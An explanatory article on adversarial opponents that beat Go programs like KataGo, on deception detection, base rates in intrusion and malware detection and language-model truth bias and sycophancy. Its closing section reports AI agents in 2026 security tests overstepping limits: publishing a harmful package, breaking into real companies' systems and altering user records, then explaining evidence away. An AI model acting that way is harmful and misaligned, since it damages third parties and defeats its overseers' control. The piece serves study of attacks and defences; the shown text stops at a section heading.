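Programs that play the board game Go learn from millions of games against an opponent that plays to win, while image classifiers ordinarily train without facing attackers. Weak players can still beat these Go programs with certain tactics, so training against an opponent is not enough to remove a learner's weaknesses.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

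A Go program that loses to amateurs has beaten KataGo, a leading program today, almost every time. The programmer David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download it. Computers overtook people at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he needed a two-stone handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

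### Learning from self-play

Wu named KataGo after *kata*, the martial-arts movements that people practise without an opponent. He explains its training in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from about March 2026. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries the most likely moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and extends the most promising lines. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. KataGo uses it to play both sides of a game, which is called *self-play*. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the player who won. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

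Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, as in penny matching. But real self-play covers only the positions that the program's own choices produce. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the side that owns the group won't defend it, and the other side, which uses the same network, won't attack it. The group survives, which seems to confirm the mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that programs get stuck in this sort of error because their only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way.

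Self-play seldom produces large rings of stones that aren't already safe. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo's training site lists over 95 million self-play games since 2020, so at that rate fewer than about 95,000 would have contained one.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running a copy of KataGo but not seeing its weights. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

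The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

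Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a very different adversary, which took about 14% as much compute to train as KataGo. It won by capturing a huge ring of KataGo's stones. Search is usually measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, this adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even with the patch removed. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring.

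The adversary beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, yet it plays badly by ordinary standards and lost to a weak amateur on the research team. Like Shannon's penny-matching machine, it wins by exploiting patterns in its opponent's play.

### Why rings of stones cause trouble

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the attack for general readers, describes the steps. The attacker starts a small group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it. As KataGo's stones link up into a ring, the attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside and begins to fill its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but it plays non-urgent moves elsewhere until it is too late.

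In the discussion below the guide, Wu suggests that KataGo's network miscounts the ring's liberties. Its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, so a count along a group has to travel step by step. At each stone, the network could add that stone's liberties to a running total from one side and pass the sum to the other. On a chain with two ends, the totals from both directions add up to the right number, but a ring has no end where the counting should stop, so the network could count the same liberties more than once.

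Suppose a program's ring of stones has 6 liberties. If the network adds them up both clockwise and anticlockwise, it might count each one twice and get 12. Another lap in each direction would make it 24. If the attacker's inner group also has 6 liberties, whoever moves first wins the race to capture the other. But a program that counts 12 against 6 would calculate that it can play elsewhere and still win.

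Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't prove that the network counts in this way. Wu was over 70% confident in the broad explanation. The simple count would be right in more than 99.9% of games, so learning a harder one would improve the network's results very little in training.

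A rule of thumb from the Go Magic interview also fails on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that loops back on itself, such an eye can be real. Wu says this fools people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once somebody explains it.

### Other programs and human players

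Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any human. These rates are low, but still higher than a weak player should achieve. One of the researchers calculated that a player who beat the world number one 3.5% of the time would rank among the top 250 in the world. The adversary also predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong. Wu checked test positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged rings.

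People can use the tactic without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the tactic to beat several programs.

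In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be hopeless. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he called this a bug and said it worked even with a nine-stone handicap. He didn't mention rings, but his account of weak programs beating strong ones, and of people then copying them, closely matches this research. He also said he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the tactic, though this is a guess.

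### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested whether better training or a different network could remove the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a program that beat the old adversary might have learned to counter only that particular attack.

KataGo's developers had already begun defending against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training soon stopped the original adversary, but Wang's team trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023. Tseng's team attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much of the defensive training.

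The researchers' own defence was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. This is close to adversarial training in image recognition, except that the attacker makes legal moves instead of altering pixels.

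The last defence used a different network design, a *vision transformer*, in which each layer can combine information from the whole board. This might avoid the problem if it was caused by passing information between neighbouring points. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's |
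|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| Same | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| Same | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| Same | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, from the final round | 59% | 26% |
| Same | 65,536 | Ring, from the final round | 42% | 26% |
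| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

Every defence failed against at least one new adversary, and nearly all the adversaries used a ring. The rings differed in size, shape and what they enclosed, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if nobody of ordinary skill could take over at its worst moments and reliably do better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur would almost always capture the inner group in time.

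The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at normal Go. The undefended network it started from won 66% of games against it. A limited training budget may cause this trade-off between strength and robustness. It isn't inherent to Go, because perfect play would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

The "gift" adversary exploited a different weakness. Most versions of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones in a shape where it could normally capture one back, but this rule blocked the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the version of the rule. The choice of version almost never matters, so he thinks the network learned to ignore it, even in the rare case where it decides the game.

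The vision transformer's failure suggests that neighbour-to-neighbour processing isn't the whole cause. The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, even won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. But the adversary trained against the transformer took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer itself, so this experiment doesn't show that transformers can be beaten with little compute. The design may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining the two designs was better at recognizing rings in 24 of the original adversary's games, though Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as still vulnerable. KataGo's *Extra Networks* also cautions that a network with very few layers may be unusually weak with very large groups, because it can't take in the whole board. These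 results best fit the explanation that rings are rare in self-play and that the network's design affects how badly it handles them.

### Deeper search and more varied opponents

Searching further ahead helps a program resist these tactics, but it can take a lot of time and computing power. Against the original adversary, undefended KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so chance could explain the difference between them. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

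The search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that capture it. Search catches errors more easily when they show up within a few moves. The gift attack takes only two or three moves to play out, and Wu says search fixes it more easily than the ring attacks. More search also weakened the separately trained adversary in the table, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The final-round adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

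More varied training has worked better, at least against attacks that don't change. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, and Tseng and colleagues found that this took little compute compared with finding the attack. But learning to handle one ring did not reliably help the network handle the next. Wu points out that fights around rings vary in many ways, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye, whether the inner group can survive and how many liberties each group has. Even eight such features with two possibilities each would give 256 kinds of fight. Ordinary fights vary as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn.

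By 2026, according to Wu, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination will probably defeat the network. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. That report comes from a vendor and covers ordinary analysis. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries.

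The opponent KataGo faced in its training games shared its blind spots. Wang and colleagues know of no one among the program's many users since 2019 who exploited the weakness before their study. Finding it took an opponent rewarded only for beating KataGo, regardless of how well it played otherwise. Training against such opponents is hard, since finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

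Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation, or training against a whole population of different players. They also mention counterfactual regret minimization, a method that reduces regret at each decision and has beaten professional poker players. They didn't test any of these on Go. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while under attack. Their adversaries all trained against frozen programs, which could lose the same way thousands of times without changing how they played.

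## Detecting attacks among mostly honest traffic

The programs that exploited KataGo played it thousands of times in a row. An employee reading email or a program monitoring a computer network encounters attackers far less often. Nearly everything they examine is harmless, so they are almost always right to assume that the next item is harmless, and attackers depend on that assumption.

### Why people believe what they hear

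Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, calls this habit the *truth default*. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he explains that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious, and usually don't even think to doubt a message. He thinks this is good, because communication couldn't work without it and most people are honest most of the time. In his IAI essay *When to believe lies*, he imagines a world where nobody could take honesty for granted and everybody would get bogged down checking each piece of information.

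*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists some of the things that can make people stop assuming others are honest, including hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties. But in an experiment that Levine and Steven McCornack published in 1990, even the participants who had been made most suspicious still leaned towards belief. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking and later came to see it as adaptive. He credits Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox as one source of his theory, which treats believing others as a simple rule that suits an environment where lies are rare.

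A truth default means not considering whether someone is lying, while *truth bias* is the tendency to answer "true" too often when asked whether a statement is true.

How well believing messages by default serves people depends on the stakes as well as on how common lies are. If one message in 20 is a lie and believing it wastes an hour, the expected loss per message is three minutes, so a check that takes longer isn't worth making, even if it never fails. If the message asks for a transfer of $50,000, the expected loss at the same odds is $2,500, so a phone call to check is well worth making.

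### How accuracy depends on the share of lies

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). The judges had no special aids or training. On average they correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% of all statements. If a share $t$ of messages is true and these rates stay the same, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.61\,t + 0.47\,(1-t).$$

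The table compares such judges with someone who believes every message. The last column shows how often the judges are right when they call a message a lie.

| Share of messages that are true | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything | Judges' accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 0% | 47% | 0% | 100% |

If 95% of messages were true, the judges would call about 394 of every 1,000 messages lies, but only about 24 of those would be lies. Believing every message is more accurate than relying on the judges when more than about 55% of messages are true.

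The judges in these experiments knew they were looking for lies, and usually half of the statements were false. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and examines the effects of that even split. In daily life, people who never suspect a lie would make far fewer accusations than the judges did. They would be right nearly 95% of the time but miss almost every lie.

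Averages over all messages also don't show how a fraudster's victim fares. If everything the fraudster writes is false, the bottom row of the table applies to the whole exchange. A suspicious victim might catch about half of the lies, and one who stays in the default catches none.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reviews evidence that professionals such as police officers are not significantly better than other people at detecting lies. Structured interviews and systematic scoring of what a person said can reach about 70% accuracy, but they take a trained person's time for every case. If 95% of statements were true, a method that correctly classified 70% of truths and 70% of lies would still be wrong in about nine of ten accusations.

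### An experiment with rare email attacks

The calculation above assumes that people catch the same share of lies however rare lies are. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested a similar assumption in 2018. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60).

Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher rates. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. The 47% in the table is therefore probably too high for an inbox where lies are rare.

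Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which a filter that blocks most attacks makes people worse at spotting the remaining ones, because those have become rarer. This reduces the filter's benefit but need not cancel it. If a filter cuts the number of attacks from 60 to 3, and people then miss 40% of them instead of 20%, the number that succeed still falls from 12 to about 1. The filter would do harm only if the share people missed rose more than twentyfold.

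### Whether language models are more trusting than people

Companies could give some of this work to language models, which don't get bored, but early models were even more likely than people to judge messages true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), which collected nearly 1,000 judgements, people judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, and the models 67% to 99%. GPT-4 also showed a truth default, meaning that it didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the researchers asked about it.

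In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with three different instructions. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, judged an average of 59% of the reviews to be honest, compared with 71% for ordinary models. Barkett and colleagues describe even 59% as above human levels, but it is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

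Acceptance rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 91% of the reviews, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 45%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, accepted 79%, compared with 55% for its ordinary model, V3. The instructions also affected the rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 66.5% of the reviews when the question was neutral, but an average of only 34% under the other two instructions, which mentioned deception more directly.

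Another model was strongly biased the other way, toward judging that people were lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 experiments. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of truths and lies, its accuracy is 53%, about the same as people's. If 95% of statements were true, its accuracy would fall to 23%.

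The same model shifted towards labelling statements as true when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and its accuracy was highest there, at 57.7%. Markowitz and Levine found that it generally labelled statements as lies more often than people did, and was less accurate. Its labelling evidently changed with the setting, but this didn't make it much better at telling truths from lies.

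Some of the better scores may reflect how researchers collect lies. OpenAI's o3 classified 74.5% of the hotel reviews correctly under one of the instructions. But the honest reviews came from real customers, while researchers had asked people to write the fake ones. A model could partly be telling the two sources apart, much as an image classifier can recognize a bird by its background.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such clues. They asked people to argue for a statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true, so somebody who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth would be deceiving readers by arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

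Models that did well on other collections did little better than chance on this one. Given simple instructions, language models, including larger ones, called most of the arguments honest. They tended to treat factual accuracy and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. Asking them to reason step by step made them call too many arguments dishonest. Verbal cues that accompanied lying in one collection did not do so in others. This test is harder than detecting an attacker's email, which usually makes claims that somebody can check, but it suggests that text alone may reveal very little about a writer's sincerity.

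A model can also start with the right answer and give it up under pressure. Training on human ratings can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of reasoning and ordinary models from three laboratories. Giving in to pressure lowered their accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and the reasoning models drifted as much as the ordinary ones. This matters when a model talks to the person it is judging, because a dishonest person can argue against a correct judgment.

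These studies don't support any general claim that language models are more or less trusting than people. Results vary with the model, the instructions and the kind of statement, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. A company that wants to use one would need to measure both error rates on its own messages, with the usual mix of honest and deceptive ones.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

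The same arithmetic applies, with more extreme numbers, to a program that watches a network for break-ins. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and the program raises an alarm for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. Among a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

In general, write $b$ for the base rate of attacks, $d$ for the share of attacks that set off an alarm and $f$ for the share of harmless events that do. Bayes' theorem gives

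$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test that has these same figures. Most people expect a positive result from a 99% accurate test to mean they are almost certainly ill, and Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too.

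He then applied the formula to a small office network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that the network produced a million log records a day and had two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. That makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. If the detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm for one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it raised a false alarm for one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

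Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the network has 100,000 events a day. The stricter detector raises about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. The looser one raises about 100 false alarms a day, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond at that rate.

Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of alarms that are right. If the stricter detector caught only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms would still be right. The false alarm rate matters much more because harmless events are so numerous. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a rate of one in 100,000 while catching even half of the attacks. His figures were assumptions about one kind of network in 1999, but he expected the problem to grow, since faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionately more intruders.

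A security officer who learns to ignore alarms is making a reasonable inference from experience, because most alarms are false. But the officer also learns to ignore the real ones, as the workers in the email experiment may have done.

Independent evidence can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines each of the 10,098 alarms from the first example. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. But this works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same harmless backup program, the second detector will remove almost none of the false alarms.

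Operators can also change how they respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead of treating each alarm as a reason to act.

### Unusual activity and hostile activity

Axelsson divides detectors into two kinds. *Policy detection* looks for behaviour that someone has forbidden in advance. *Anomaly detection* flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. Anomaly detection goes back to a report by James Anderson, who wanted to catch intruders who were using other people's accounts. He suggested looking for use at odd hours and for abnormal amounts or patterns of activity.

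Anomaly detection relies on the prior that unusual activity is likely to be hostile. It seems well suited to security because it doesn't require examples of attacks, but this prior can be wrong. An accountant who opens thousands of files at two in the morning before a tax deadline is doing something unusual but harmless. A dishonest employee may steal records that she opens every day as part of her job.

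Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued against relying on this prior in 2010. They said machine learning is better at recognizing more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. Product recommenders and spam filters have plenty of examples of everything they need to recognize. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and must treat everything else as suspect. Because network traffic varies so much, this includes a lot of innocent activity.

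They also pointed out that a bad book recommendation does little harm, while each false alarm takes an analyst's time. Even when the system correctly reports something abnormal, the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

Detection is even harder when attacks are rare. Suppose an anomaly detector flags the most unusual 1% of a million events, and 100 of the million are attacks. Even if all 100 attacks are among the 10,000 flagged events, 99% of the alarms will be false. The detector would be useful only if attacks were far more unusual than nearly all of the odd but harmless things people do.

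Policy detection can find only attacks its designers thought of. Axelsson notes that a more general rule catches more variations of an attack but is also more likely to react to harmless activity.

### Malware classifiers and the order of time

Good test results don't necessarily resolve these doubts. Axelsson discusses a 1998 evaluation in which some detectors had low false alarm rates, but their developers had already worked with data very similar to the test data. Later research on malware (malicious software) measured how misleading such tests can be.

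*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless. One, Drebin, checks many features, including the permissions an app requests and the system functions it uses. Another, MaMaDroid, looks at which functions call which others. Published scores for such programs had reached 0.99 out of 1.

The score in question is $F_1$, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of malicious apps that the program catches. Then

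$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Researchers usually measured the performance of malware classifiers by cross-validation, which commonly splits the data at random into ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth. Apps from every period then end up in both training and testing. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a classifier trained on one member of a family can often recognize the others. But in use, it would have to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained.

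Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. A longer study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, extended the test to 2018 with 259,230 apps. It also examined DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin, in more depth. In both studies about 10% of the apps were malicious, close to several estimates for Android apps in general.

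| Classifier and period | $F_1$ with periods mixed | $F_1$ when trained only on earlier apps |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Another common error is to test a classifier on data with an unrealistic base rate of malware. One of the best published scores for MaMaDroid came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for an $F_1$ of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, and its $F_1$ rises to 0.89. The classifier is no better, but the second test has fewer harmless apps that it could wrongly flag.

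These mistakes were widespread, and Pendlebury and colleagues include their own earlier work among the studies that contain them. Daniel Arp, who also worked on the 2024 study, led a 2022 review of 30 papers from leading security conferences. The reviewers checked for ten common pitfalls in the use of machine learning, such as unrepresentative data and training on information that wouldn't be available in practice, and found at least three in every paper.

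Ageing classifiers mostly fail by labelling attacks as harmless. Over the four years of Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin's monthly precision averaged 0.75 and its recall only 0.39. It missed 13,251 malicious apps and flagged 3,201 harmless ones. Training mostly on harmless apps may lead a program to label unfamiliar apps harmless, similar to the truth default in people.

Designers can make a classifier flag more apps by training it on a higher proportion of malware. When malware made up 95% of Drebin's training set, the number of malicious apps it missed fell to 5,878, but the number of harmless apps it flagged rose to 48,891. The best mixture for $F_1$ raised the average $F_1$ only from 0.50 to 0.51. As with the language models used to assess honesty, changing how readily the classifier flagged apps mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

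Kan and colleagues found much less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android malware. A classifier for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android does. Ten weeks may also be too short for much drift to appear. The Windows classifier's drop at the start of 2018 may partly reflect how its data was selected, because the people who assembled the data deliberately included more elusive malware from that year.

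### Rarity, change and adaptation

A detector can fail because attacks are rare, because traffic has changed since its training, or because attackers have adapted to it. Rarity is a problem from the first day, even if nothing changes. Traffic can change without hostile intent, as when a company installs software whose traffic was not in the training data. Attackers have a reason to adapt when the detector succeeds, because their existing methods fail.

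The detector from the earlier example shows how hard these causes can be to tell apart. The table gives its results for a million events with 100 attacks. In the second row, new office software has doubled the false alarm rate. In the third, attackers have found methods that the detector catches only half the time.

| Situation | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
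| Attacks are rare, and nothing has changed | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| Harmless activity has changed | 99 | 19,998 | 0.49% |
| Attackers have adapted | 50 | 9,999 | 0.50% |

The last two rows have almost the same share of correct alarms. The operators would notice the new software at once, because their workload would double. They might not notice that the attackers had adapted, since the total number of alarms would fall by less than 1%. To find out, they would need other evidence of attacks, such as planned tests or later reports of damage.

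The malware studies can't fully separate ordinary change from adaptation by attackers either. New malware families may appear because defences blocked the old ones, or because Android changed and offered new functions to all developers, honest or not. Malware authors had little reason to respond to Drebin in particular, an academic program, but good reason to respond to commercial antivirus products that look for similar things. A cleaner test would compare two equally good detectors, one widely used and one kept secret. If the secret one lost accuracy just as fast, ordinary change would be the more likely cause.

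Retraining on recent data helps with ordinary change and can catch up with attackers who have adapted, though those attackers will adapt again. It doesn't solve the problem that attacks are rare. When nearly all events are honest, even an up-to-date detector with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million events.

### Retraining and incentives

Defenders can reasonably reply that a detector may only need to be good enough until its next update. Spam filters and antivirus products, for example, receive updates frequently.

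Kan and colleagues' results partly support this. They tested how well the two Android classifiers kept up if people checked each month which new apps were malicious and added those apps to the training data. In some versions, to reduce the work, people labelled only the apps the classifier was least certain about.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in four years | Drebin's average $F_1$ | DeepDrebin's average $F_1$ |
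|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All | about 200,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 42 a month, gave nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Full retraining brought the scores close to the inflated ones from tests that mixed the periods, so most of the decay was reversible.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Both studies took their labels from antivirus products, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that those products' classifications of an app become stable only after about a year. Anyone retraining a classifier this month would have to use less reliable labels for the newest apps, which matter most. A classifier's uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which apps need labelling, because it can misclassify a new kind of malware with high confidence.

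Another remedy is to let the classifier set uncertain apps aside for people to review. This avoids some mistakes, but it sends the hardest cases to human judges, who have the weaknesses described above. They may also distrust a machine's warnings, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports.

Retraining people has been less successful. Many companies teach their employees to recognize phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into revealing a password or sending money. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested such training on 12,511 people at an American financial technology company and found it ineffective, as earlier research had. Truth-default theory suggests that training fails partly because it teaches people what to look for once they are suspicious, while the readers who fall for phishing never become suspicious.

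Organizations can instead change what an attack is worth. On Levine's account, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, so removing the reason should reduce the number of lies without anybody getting better at detecting them. An attack pays only if

$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{gain} > \text{cost}.$$

Suppose a fraudulent message costs a tenth of a cent to send, brings in $500 when it works and works once in 10,000 times without a filter. Sending these messages is profitable if more than one in 500,000 succeeds. A filter that blocks 90% of them leaves one success in 100,000, so the fraud is still profitable, but blocking 99% would make it unprofitable. If banks delay large transfers and recover 95% of the stolen money, each success brings in only $25. The break-even rate then rises to one success in 25,000, so the 90% filter is enough to make the fraud unprofitable.

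The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a mediocre detector can be adequate when something else limits the attacker's reward, and why mass fraud and a carefully prepared attack need different defences. If an attack on one company costs $5,000 and could bring in $1 million, it is profitable on average when its chance of success is above one in 200. A filter trained on mass mailings will have seen few examples like it, and the employee who receives it may not have seen a real attack for months. The company can afford to have a second person confirm every request for a payment of that size, however honest it looks.

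## AI agents that treated real computer systems as practice targets

In 2026, several AI agents taking security tests treated strangers' working computers as part of the exercise. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a long task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. The targets in such tests are normally practice machines built to be attacked. The agents' mistake was roughly the opposite of that made by an employee who pays a false invoice, mistaking an attack for ordinary business.

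On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models, after searching 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

### Four tests that reached the internet

In each test, a model had to find secret information on an invented company's machine. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests.

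The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines, probably all run by security companies that check new packages, installed it, and the model then got into one company's live database. When the machine that an internal research model of similar ability was targeting shut down on schedule, the model went looking for it, broke into an unrelated system and stopped only when it recognized a real company.

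Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its invented target, then downloaded and altered the real company's user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to quit the task, but the quit command didn't work, and it eventually gained access to a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. The models had often written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company thought they believed it. In September it withdrew that account. It now blames both the misconfiguration and two faults in the models. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that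 could do harm. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

### How the models explained the evidence away

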